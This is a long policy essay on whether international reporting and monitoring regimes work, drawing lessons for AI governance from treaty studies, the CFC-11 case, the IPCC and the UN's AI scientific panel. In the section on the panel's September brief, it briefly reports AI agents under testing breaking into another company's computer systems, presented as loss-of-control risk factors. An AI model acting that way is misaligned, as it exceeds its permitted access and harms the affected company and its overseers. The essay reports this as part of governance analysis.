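Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security showed no significant effect. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. It was associated in the studies with more child labour and worse human rights practices.

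The team also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement. Only enforcement, meaning that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence, was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in a summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that future treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" if they lack enforcement.

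This is evidence against relying on transparency alone for AI. But trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement provisions, so formal punishment can't be the only thing that matters. In those fields, the pressure to comply may come from investors and trading partners, as it does from banks for the FATF.

Pooling such different studies also has serious limits. A Z-statistic mixes the size of an effect with the precision of the measurement. An effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.25 scores 4, while an effect of 10 with a standard error of 8 scores 1.25, although the second treaty may have done far more good. Finding no significant effect for a whole field doesn't show that every treaty in it failed, and Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties may lack rigorous studies. Governments also don't choose treaty designs at random, and may agree to enforcement mainly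 when they already expect to comply.

The result for the children's convention is especially doubtful because almost every country has joined it, leaving few non-members for comparison. Human rights monitors have also become stricter over time, as the political scientist Christopher Fariss has argued, so a country's ratings can get worse while its behaviour stays the same or improves.

Studies found larger effects when they looked at governments immediately after signing than when they looked later. Poirier thinks the negotiations themselves may change behaviour, because they bring officials together and attract attention. Another possible explanation is that governments sign just after changing their policies for other reasons.

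### The dispute over IMF commitments

Political scientists argued over this second explanation in the case of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. By accepting the article, governments promise, among other things, not to restrict payments for ordinary international business. For example, they must let an importer buy dollars to pay a foreign supplier. The IMF does not directly reward governments for accepting the article or punish them for refusing, so the decision is largely voluntary.

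Beth Simmons's 2000 study covered up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. Governments that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in about 26% of the yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76% for those that had not (1,326 of 1,746). Much of this gap could reflect differences in their economies, but after allowing for these, Simmons still found that signatories were up to 27% less likely to restrict payments. Simmons argued that a government that breaks a public promise loses credibility with investors, so signing gives it a stronger reason to avoid restrictions.

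Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data to examine what governments did before they signed. About four years before signing, the share that restricted payments fell from 70% to 31%. Over those last four years, governments' behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of signatories. This is partly because the IMF usually encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before signing.

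Some reasons for signing don't appear in any data, such as a finance minister's new enthusiasm for free markets. To allow for them, von Stein estimated three equations together:

- whether a government signs
- whether a government that has signed restricts payments
- whether a government that has not signed restricts payments

Each equation includes a term for factors missing from the data. If the missing factors behind signing were unrelated to those behind restricting payments, an ordinary comparison of signatories and non-signatories would be fair. For signatories, von Stein estimated a correlation of −0.53 between the two terms, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the unmeasured factors that led governments to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. After allowing for this, von Stein found that the commitment itself had little effect.

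Von Stein considers it unlikely that governments removed their restrictions early because they planned to sign and wanted a good reputation. Behaviour got slightly worse again about two years after signing, which would have damaged any such reputation. And long before they were close to signing, future signatories already had fewer restrictions than countries that never signed.

Simmons and Hopkins replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They argue that a treaty can both attract governments that already behave well and improve their behaviour, so evidence of the first effect doesn't disprove the second. They also criticise von Stein's method for its strong assumptions about how the hidden factors are distributed, and say that selection bias explains little of the difference between the two results.

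Their first point is clearly right. The second is also fair, since nobody can observe the hidden factors and the estimate of how they are related depends on the model. Von Stein makes a convincing case that simple comparisons exaggerate what a commitment achieves, but a weaker one that it achieves almost nothing. Anyone judging an AI reporting scheme should therefore look at what its members were doing several years before they joined.

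### Repeated reports on human rights

Each of the nine core UN human rights treaties has a committee that receives reports from member governments, and this reporting continues for decades after a government signs. The committee questions officials about each report and publishes its criticisms and recommendations. It can't fine a government or order sanctions, and it has little power to punish one that doesn't report at all.

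Statistical studies nevertheless find that governments improve as they repeat this process. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020) finds that those that take part more often have less discrimination against women and fewer violations of physical integrity, which include torture. Governments that report did not start out with better rights records than those that don't. This makes selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a government may start reporting regularly when it decides to reform.

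These studies make a different comparison from the 2022 synthesis, which seems to conflict with them because it found no significant effect for human rights treaties and no benefit from transparency rules. A country can join a treaty and then ignore its committee for ten years. Unlike a study of reporting, a study that compares members with non-members counts that country as a full participant.

Creamer and Simmons propose four ways in which reporting could lead to better treatment of citizens:

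- Officials who regularly answer a committee's questions may come to share its standards.
- Ministries learn to collect and analyse information about problems they had not measured before.
- Campaigners and journalists use the report and the committee's criticisms to demand changes at home.
- The committee's opinions influence the development of law, especially in regional human rights systems.

They find evidence that each of these happens. Reports have become more thorough and candid, local groups submit more "shadow reports" challenging the official version, and local media cover the reviews. But they do not test whether any of the four causes the improvement. An earlier study, *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019), connects reviews under the convention against torture to domestic politics through civil society, the media and legislation.

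If reporting changes behaviour mainly through domestic pressure, it should work best where people are free to apply that pressure. A government that jails its critics and controls the newspapers can send a report to Geneva with little risk of criticism at home. The committees are also underfunded and have long backlogs, and some officials probably treat the reports as a formality.

Creamer and Simmons also describe a case involving companies, which may be a closer parallel to AI. In 2010 the United States required companies to disclose whether certain minerals in their products came from mines controlled by armed groups in the Congo. The first reports were almost useless, because companies typically wrote that they couldn't tell. Some companies then began tracing their suppliers, and outside auditors learned to certify minerals as "conflict free". Poor early reports from AI developers would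 therefore not prove that reporting is pointless. But domestic rules like these usually carry penalties, which most international reporting lacks.

### CFC-11 and the ozone treaty

The clearest success for monitoring without international punishment began with false or incomplete reports. CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to end its production by 2010, and they had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam still leaked the gas, but scientists expected the leaks to shrink as less of it remained.

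*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, May 2018) reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air, measured at remote sites, was falling only about half as fast as before 2012.

A rough calculation shows how scientists can work out emissions from such measurements. In the mid-2010s the atmosphere held about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11. An average molecule lasts about 57.5 years, so natural processes destroyed roughly 95,000 tonnes a year (5.5 million ÷ 57.5). But the total was falling by only about 25,000 tonnes a year, so new emissions must have made up the difference of about 70,000 tonnes. Montzka and colleagues' more careful model gives 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016, up about 25% from 54,000 in 2002–2012.

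Two other clues pointed to a source in the northern hemisphere. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres had grown by half. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 was also rising and falling with industrial pollutants in air arriving from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2012.

Montzka and colleagues considered several innocent explanations. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11 from foam, but the amount needed to explain the increase seemed implausibly large, and the increase would probably have started in rich countries, which had used most of the gas in the 1970s. Changes in air circulation might explain half of the apparent increase at most. They concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

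Their stations were too far away to locate the source exactly. A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which recorded spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, 2019). The spikes had grown since 2012. The team combined the measurements with weather data to simulate where the air had come from, and traced the increase mainly to Shandong, Hebei and nearby Chinese provinces (Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*).

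Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That rise accounts for 40% to 60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Nobody has firmly established where the rest came from, partly because many regions have no suitable stations nearby.

Air samples could not identify the factories responsible, or even the industry. The *New York Times* and the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency provided that evidence in 2018, when they reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* reports that the Chinese authorities had identified and closed some illegal production plants by the time the 2019 study came out.

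The ozone treaty's members met in Quito in November 2018 and asked the treaty's scientific and technical panels to investigate the emissions. They also asked governments to share what they knew. They did not declare China in breach or suspend any of its rights. The Chinese government could treat the problem as a crime by some of its companies, which was probably easier than admitting it had broken a treaty.

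Emissions from eastern China then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) estimates that they dropped from roughly 14,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017 to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, back to the level before the increase. Global emissions also fell.

The timing makes it likely that exposure led to enforcement and that enforcement cut the emissions. International pressure probably mattered too, since China could not credibly have denied the emissions once stations in two neighbouring countries had recorded the gas. Other governments did not punish China, but China acted against the producers. The case is therefore good evidence that a government may enforce a rule at home without the threat of sanctions, but much weaker evidence that the producers would have stopped without enforcement.

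The success was also slow, since emissions had been rising for about five years before scientists published their findings. The Conversation (2019) described gaps in the monitoring network and called for more stations to catch the next violation sooner.

Researchers have since found other unexpected emissions. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports an increase in emissions of one of the gases that replaced CFC-11 in foam. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that factories there were still releasing about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-destroying chemical. Companies may legally use carbon tetrachloride as an ingredient in making other chemicals, so finding it in the air does not by itself prove a violation.

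### The Paris Agreement's first transparency reports

The Paris Agreement on climate change relies on reporting even more than the ozone treaty does. Each government chooses its own target for cutting emissions. Every two years it must publish a transparency report with an inventory of its emissions, its policies and its progress towards the target. Rich countries also report the help they give to poorer ones. The least developed countries and small island states may report at their own discretion, according to the UN climate body's (UNFCCC) page *Biennial Transparency Reports*.

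The first reports were due by 31 December 2024. Oeko-Institut's *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement* (2025) found that 86 members met the deadline. That was about 44% of the 195 members at the time. Another twelve sent related information but no report. By 15 April 2025, 101 members had reported, and their submissions covered about 75% of global emissions in 2020, according to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025).

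The second figure is more encouraging, because a missing report from a small island matters much less than one from a large industrial country. Many of the governments that missed the deadline probably lacked staff or data. A UN-backed programme helped 46 countries with their first reports, and its experts checked 27 drafts before submission, according to UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *CBIT-GSP supports 46 countries in first Biennial Transparency Report submissions*.

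Every report goes to a team of technical experts, who check whether the information is complete and consistent with the rules and can suggest improvements. Under rules that governments adopted in 2018, the experts may not make political judgements or say whether a country's target, its policies or the aid it gives is adequate. If a government sets itself an easy target, meets it and reports this accurately, the experts have nothing to criticise. After the review, other governments can ask questions in a public session, which the agreement calls "facilitative".

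If a government files its report late or not at all, a committee can take up the case, talk to the government, help it find money or expertise, recommend a plan, and publish a finding of fact that the report is missing. It can't impose a penalty. Nor can it penalise a government that files an excellent report showing that it has missed its target.

It is too early to say whether these reports will reduce emissions, because the first ones contain data only up to 2022 and the second are due on 31 December 2026. Checking them is also harder than tracing CFC-11 was. CFC-11 has no natural source, and nobody was supposed to be making it, so any unexplained increase was suspicious. Carbon dioxide also comes from forests, soils and oceans, and every country is still allowed to emit it. Even a perfect measurement would not show that a government had broken its promise unless the promise set a clear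 target.

### When reporting works

Reporting seems to depend most on outside measurement when somebody has a reason to hide something. The official CFC-11 figures looked fine for years while emissions rose, and reading them more carefully could not have corrected them. Health reporting has the same weakness. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* reports that experts routinely question governments' assessments of their own readiness for epidemics because such assessments are easy to manipulate. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced outside evaluations in response, but they are voluntary, and countries have made limited use of them.

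Somebody also has to use the findings. For torture, this may be a local campaign group with a member of parliament on its side. For CFC-11, it was scientists, journalists, other governments and eventually Chinese regulators. When nobody with influence takes up an issue, a good report may have no effect. The WHO's voluntary code on recruiting doctors and nurses from abroad is meant to discourage rich countries from draining poorer ones of staff. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined four rich countries four years after the code was adopted, and most interviewees knew of no significant policy change it had caused. The study suggests that such agreements need incentives that match the participants' interests, ways to promote compliance, and well-funded groups that push for action. Hospitals short of nurses have a strong reason to keep recruiting, while the patients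 who lose out live abroad and can't vote in the recruiting country.

Help with compliance matters most for governments that want to comply but can't. The ozone treaty has a fund that pays developing countries to replace banned chemicals and to employ the officials who prepare their reports. This support is probably a large part of why those countries stayed in the treaty and improved their reporting. But it does little to stop deliberate cheating. The fund had already paid China to close its CFC factories before illegal ones appeared there.

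The last condition is that complying should require little sacrifice. Foam makers had legal alternatives to CFC-11, so China could close the illegal plants without giving up insulation or slowing its economy. Even so, a fairly small saving tempted some manufacturers to break the ban. A government may think it has much more to lose if it is asked to cut its use of coal, or to stop interrogators from using torture when it fears a rebellion.

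Reporting rules might be enough to get most AI developers to publish test results and report serious incidents, which they could do at modest cost. But developers have no cheap substitute for a more capable model, and the ozone treaty's record gives little reason to think reporting alone would lead any of them to delay one.

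## Should governments approve the findings? The IPCC and the UN's AI panel

The scientists who discovered the rise in CFC-11 did not need any government's permission to publish their finding. At the IPCC, governments approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line, and this is the part of its reports that officials are most likely to read. The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, who took up their posts in February 2026, decide among themselves what to publish, without government approval.

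### What the IPCC gains from approval

Approving a text does not always stop governments from disowning it later, though it is supposed to make that hard. In October 2018, governments meeting in South Korea approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and offered only to "note" it. The United States had said from the start that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

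Approval still helped, since the four governments disputed the report's status and not whether particular sentences were true. Negotiators could keep using its figures, and they put them into the Glasgow agreement three years later. But a government can evidently approve a finding and then try to stop anyone from acting on it.

Governments' comments can also improve a summary. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts with final texts and found that recent summaries had grown by 17% to 53% during government review and approval. They also followed one summary through every stage and found that its authors made most of the changes before the approval session, and that these mainly made the text clearer and more rigorous. The exceptions were politically sensitive passages on which governments could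 not agree, which got shorter.

### What approval costs

Governments made their best-known cuts in Berlin in April 2014, when they approved the summary of an IPCC report on reducing emissions. Robert Stavins, an American economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained afterwards that governments had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject and would accept only sentences that made none of them uncomfortable. They also removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, which might have suggested who should reduce emissions the most.

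The full chapters kept this material, so governments did not suppress the research. But few ministers read the chapters. If governments approved a summary on AI in the same way, they would probably argue hardest over findings that named a country or its companies, such as which developers' models had failed safety tests. Those are the findings other governments most need, and most of them would concern the United States and China.

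Approval is also slow. The March 2023 session on the final summary of the sixth assessment overran by two days, and some delegates from poorer countries had to leave before it ended. A procedure meant to give every country a say can therefore favour those that can afford large delegations and flexible flights.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

Government approval did not prevent the IPCC's most embarrassing mistake. Its fourth assessment, in 2007, claimed that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Glaciers of that size could not melt nearly that fast, and the IPCC admitted the error in January 2010. The claim was in one of the long chapters, not in the summary that governments had approved.

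The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In its August 2010 report, the council judged the process successful overall. But it found that reviewers had questioned the glacier passage before publication and that the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. It recommended marking unpublished sources clearly and giving more authority to review editors, who check how authors respond to criticism. The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy, so the council recommended one, and the IPCC adopted it the following year. The council left government approval in place, but suggested that governments send written comments beforehand to save time at the session.

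Expert review and government approval therefore protect against different things. Diplomats are unlikely to notice a wrong date for a glacier's disappearance or a flawed test of an AI model. Outside specialists might catch such errors, as long as someone makes the authors answer their comments. A panel that drops government approval still needs this expert review.

### Delay without disagreement about the science

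Governments can delay a report before scientists start writing it, as the IPCC's seventh assessment shows. At four meetings between January 2024 and October 2025, governments failed to agree on when its three main parts should come out. Many, including those of the EU and small island states, wanted all three by 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Saudi Arabia and some others objected that this schedule was too tight, partly because, they said, it would leave researchers in developing countries too little time to publish work that the assessment could use.

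That concern is reasonable, since the IPCC relies mostly on published research and rich countries produce most of it. But a late report would also suit any government that does not want new findings in 2028. The IPCC decides by consensus, so a few governments can block a decision, whatever their motives. The United States, which announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the IPCC, was absent from one of the four meetings, and governments still could not agree.

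### How negotiators designed the UN panel

The governments that created the UN panel on AI disagreed about how closely to follow the IPCC. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the talks, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on administration and governance, and to have more say in nominating its experts. Rich countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel.

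The developing countries had some reason to worry. Rich countries have most of the leading AI researchers and companies, so a panel with no link to governments could easily have come to represent a few universities and firms. The final resolution, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in August 2025, gives governments no role in the text of the panel's findings but does regulate who sits on the panel. One June draft (United Nations, 2025) would have founded the panel without mentioning geography. The next draft added "balanced geographic representation", which stayed in the final resolution. Developing countries probably gained the most from that phrase.

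Under the resolution, the panel publishes one summary report a year, and shorter "thematic briefs" when it thinks they are needed. The reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and must leave out military AI. The panel's two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Governments can ask questions there, but they don't vote on the findings.

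Governments agreed more easily that technology companies and the UN itself should have little influence. Oweke says that governments did not want to entrust the panel's secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies because UN agencies compete for money and mandates. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from two other UN agencies. It adds that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

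### Choosing the 40 experts

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call in the autumn of 2025. Guterres recommended 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one. At its first meeting, in March 2026, the panel elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who led the British-commissioned report on AI safety, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

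The General Assembly normally makes appointments like those to the AI panel without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, by the United States and Paraguay. The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Inquirer.

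If the UN's AI panel had followed the IPCC's consensus rule, a determined American objection could have stopped it from publishing anything. The US objection did not stop it, and two Americans serve on the panel in a personal capacity. But the US government has never accepted the panel's authority, so it can reject the findings without going back on anything it approved. A panel can publish without the consent of the country with the most advanced AI companies, but it may then have trouble getting that country to listen.

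Keeping the companies out proved harder. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, according to Oweke's Council on Foreign Relations article. Including some industry members is defensible, because excluding them would have removed some of the few people who know how developers build and test new models. The weakness is that the UN General Assembly's resolution requires members to keep disclosing their conflicts of interest but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. In the same resolution, the Assembly does tell donors to make their contributions to the panel public.

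### Rules the panel wrote for itself

The IPCC's member governments decide its rules of procedure. The resolution on the AI panel does not specify who should write the panel's rules or what they should cover, because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. At the February vote, the British representative therefore urged the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

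The co-chairs described their methods to the General Assembly on 19 June. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, gives this account:

- The members divided into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and let everyone read every group's drafts.
- A smaller editorial group, open to any member, met weekly to settle urgent questions.
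- Before publication, each member read the whole report and could refuse to sign it. The report would then have recorded the disagreement, but one member could not block the rest.

No member refused to sign, which may mean that they all agreed or that they had already removed whatever anyone strongly disliked. Ressa told the Assembly that 40 scientists who must reach consensus "build toward the center", and that governments should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Scientists can therefore soften a report even when no diplomats take part, much as critics say happens in IPCC approval sessions.

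The British representative asked again in June whether the panel would publish its methods, and how its members shared the drafting with non-members. The co-chairs described their work in some detail but did not promise to publish anything. Ressa said the panel strictly limited who could see its documents, to protect it from interference. Bengio said it might set up a way to consult outside experts. At the IPCC, by contrast, anyone can read the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. Secrecy during drafting may well protect the authors' independence, but it is harder to justify once the report is out.

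Governments still tried to influence the reports through requests. The developing countries' statement asked whether the first report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped the report's recommendations would be practical. India wanted the panel to keep strictly to its mandate and avoid prescribing policy. The EU suggested topics for briefs, including cybersecurity, jobs, children and the environment, and asked how the panel would handle members' links to technology companies. Bengio answered the requests for recommendations by saying that the panel makes none, because it would quickly become politicised if it did.

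This refusal protects the scientists, but it leaves countries with few AI experts of their own without help in working out what a finding means for policy. Nepal, unlike Germany, may have no specialists to ask.

### The July report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The panel reports that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. It gives examples of AI helping radiologists find breast cancer earlier, and of people using AI for fraud and cyberattacks. It warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that most countries cannot assess the most capable models themselves.

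The report also describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time researchers have gathered it, it may be too late. Bengio told the Assembly that governments should consider how much is at stake and sometimes decide without strong evidence. This is a sensible warning, and the same delay limits any panel that summarises existing research, because even a fast report can only be as up to date as the studies it draws on.

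The panel presented the report at the Global Dialogue in Geneva a few days later, so every delegation had the same document to start from. Guterres urged leaders to use it "to act together, and without delay", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report commits no one to very much. According to its disclaimer, it represents a "broad consensus" of the panel's members, none of whom has to endorse every point, and it does not give the official views of any government or of the UN.

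### The September and November briefs

The first brief was much faster. On 21 September the panel published an assessment of how AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, that summer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), reports that three conditions researchers had warned about had occurred together in a real system: a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that humans will stay in control.

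The panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" to have it ready for the General Assembly's week of leaders' speeches. The Security Council discussed AI two days later. A report that needed governments' approval could not have been ready in time, and governments with an interest in the company's reputation might have contested every line about it.

Speed also has a drawback, because briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. The second brief, of 22 November, may be an example. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. They can use existing systems, adapt open ones to local needs, or build smaller models for particular tasks. A modest budget can be enough if a country has good local data,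 which currently attracts the least investment.

This is useful for a small country deciding how to spend its money. But the panel also concluded that such countries can "sidestep many AI risks". That fits poorly with its September brief, in which it warned that a local failure could spread across national borders. Choosing a small model for its hospitals would not protect Barbados from an attack by someone else's large model. Outside reviewers might have asked the panel to explain which risks it meant.

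The November brief came out the day before the Bridgetown summit. The summit's closing document called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries to share, according to Xinhua. The general aim matches the brief, but the emphasis on chips does not, since the panel had identified data as the neglected investment. Developing countries had also been asking for help building capacity long before the panel existed. The timing of both briefs shows that the panel can supply evidence when leaders meet, but it is only a weak sign that the leaders used it.

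### A dispute over the definition of AI

The July report has also drawn criticism for its definition of AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the definition leaves out the people who make AI. The panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU's AI Act restored only the second. The panel's definition uses neither phrase and does not mention objectives at all.

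Salvaggio argues that policymakers who adopt this language may overlook the developers' responsibility. Salvaggio also reads the definition as reflecting Bengio's concern about AI systems that act in ways their designers did not expect, and claims that such warnings work as advertising for the industry.

The wording did change, and the panel could easily have included a clause about developers. But the practical harm seems limited, because legislators can place duties on developers however a scientific report defines AI. The panel also says in its own report that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, as Salvaggio acknowledges. The claim about Bengio's influence is harder to assess. Forty people worked on the report, and without published drafts and comments, outsiders can't tell who chose the words or whether anyone objected.

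Government approval would not necessarily have produced a better definition. The OECD's member governments were the ones who removed "human-defined" in 2023.

### Fast briefs and slow approved reports

AI changes too quickly for the IPCC's full procedure. The UN AI panel's report cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, agents could complete tasks about three to eight times as long from one annual report to the next, and at least 1,200 times as long over a six-year IPCC assessment.

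For technical findings, the UN panel's independence is therefore the better choice. The panel could borrow the IPCC's safeguards without its approval sessions. Outside experts could review a brief in two or three weeks, and the panel could publish their comments, the authors' replies and the members' conflict-of-interest disclosures with it. This would slow the panel slightly but address most of the fair criticisms of its work so far.

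Government approval would be worth the drawbacks for a narrower set of questions. If governments begin negotiating rules for AI, they will need common definitions of a serious incident or a frontier model, and agreement on which tests are reliable. These change less often than the models do. A government that has approved a definition may still refuse to sign a treaty, but it will find it harder to derail the talks by disputing that definition.

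This division resembles the two-report plan of Pouget and colleagues, who also warned that a purely scientist-led process inside the UN might dilute the findings on risk while missing the political benefits of involving every government. The UN nevertheless created something close to such a process. The British-commissioned report continues as the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, and Ressa told the Assembly that the panel had relied on it. There are now two independent assessments with overlapping leadership, but none that governments have approved.

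The panel's findings on risk have not been noticeably diluted, so that part of the warning looks too pessimistic, but political commitment is still lacking. In its resolution, the UN General Assembly asked the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. As a possible remedy, governments could attach a short summary of the panel's most settled findings to these understandings and approve it every two or three years.

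Such a summary would need two protections that the IPCC lacks. Governments should have no power to change or delay the briefs it draws on. The summary should also have a deadline, after which the scientists' version comes out with any government's objections beside it. Without a deadline, one country could block the summary indefinitely, as a few have done with the timetable for the seventh climate assessment.

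The General Assembly can change the panel's terms during the session that begins in September 2027. That would be the obvious time to add a summary that governments approve, but a risky one, because some governments may ask to approve the briefs as well.

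## How monitoring bodies lose their money, access or mandate

Governments that set up a monitoring body can close it, sometimes without a majority. They have also removed an organisation's head, used inspectors to spy and cut off funding.

### The investigation of chemical attacks in Syria

In August 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The United States and Russia both supported it. Russia rejected its findings once the team put some of the blame on Russia's ally, the Syrian government, as the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* describes.

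The team could continue only if the Council renewed its mandate, and Russia vetoed the renewal three times in less than four weeks. The first veto, on 24 October 2017, came two days before the team reported on the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. Eleven of the Council's 15 members had voted for the extension, according to the UN. Russia vetoed an American draft on 16 November. The next day it vetoed a proposed 30-day extension (UN, 2017), and the mandate expired at midnight.

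For seven months after that, OPCW investigators could confirm that a chemical attack had happened but had no mandate to name the attacker. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to give the organisation that task. Russia voted against but could not veto the decision, as it could have in the Security Council, because OPCW decisions of this kind need only two-thirds of the votes cast. The new team's findings later led to Syria losing its voting rights at the OPCW.

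### The panel on North Korea and its replacement

From 2009, a Security Council panel of eight experts reported on breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea. The Council renewed the panel's mandate every year until 28 March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal. China abstained and the other 13 members voted in favour. Russia complained that the panel concentrated on "trivial matters". But Bottollier-Depois (2024), in *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN’s N.Korea sanctions*, notes that the panel had announced weeks earlier that it was investigating reports of arms transfers between North Korea and Russia.

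The sanctions on North Korea are still in force because the Council gave them no end date. Russia can block new sanctions, but it can't lift the old ones without the agreement of the other permanent members. An open-ended mandate would have protected the panel in the same way, though it might not have kept the panel working well. The Council committee that oversees the sanctions has no end date either, and Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) shows that it still had no chair for the year.

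In October 2024, 11 countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work. They are the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The team can publish without Russian consent. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and its second covered North Korean hackers and the IT workers who take jobs abroad under false identities. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the second report "one of the most comprehensive overviews" of the country's cyber operations, and notes that it drew on intelligence from companies as well as governments.

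The team has much less authority than the panel had. UN resolutions urged every government to cooperate with the panel, whereas nobody outside the 11 has any duty to answer the team's questions. The panel also had Russian and Chinese members, so findings they signed were hard to dismiss as Western propaganda. North Korea calls the team illegal and says it has nothing to do with the UN, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* (2026). A group of like-minded countries can apparently replace a UN panel's research fairly well, but neutral governments have less reason to act on the results.

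### The removal of José Bustani

The OPCW's member states dismissed its first head, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, in April 2002, about a year into his second four-year term. The United States had campaigned for his removal for nearly three months, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was making its case for war.

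Brugger (2002) reports that 48 countries voted to remove Bustani, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against it, and it passed with 87% (48 of 55). If abstentions had counted toward the total, it would have failed, because only 49% of the delegations taking part (48 of 98) supported it.

Bustani challenged his dismissal before the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international organisations. In *Judgment No. 2232* (2003), the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful because a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and members can't cut it short at their political discretion. It awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 in damages, but by then the OPCW had a new head.

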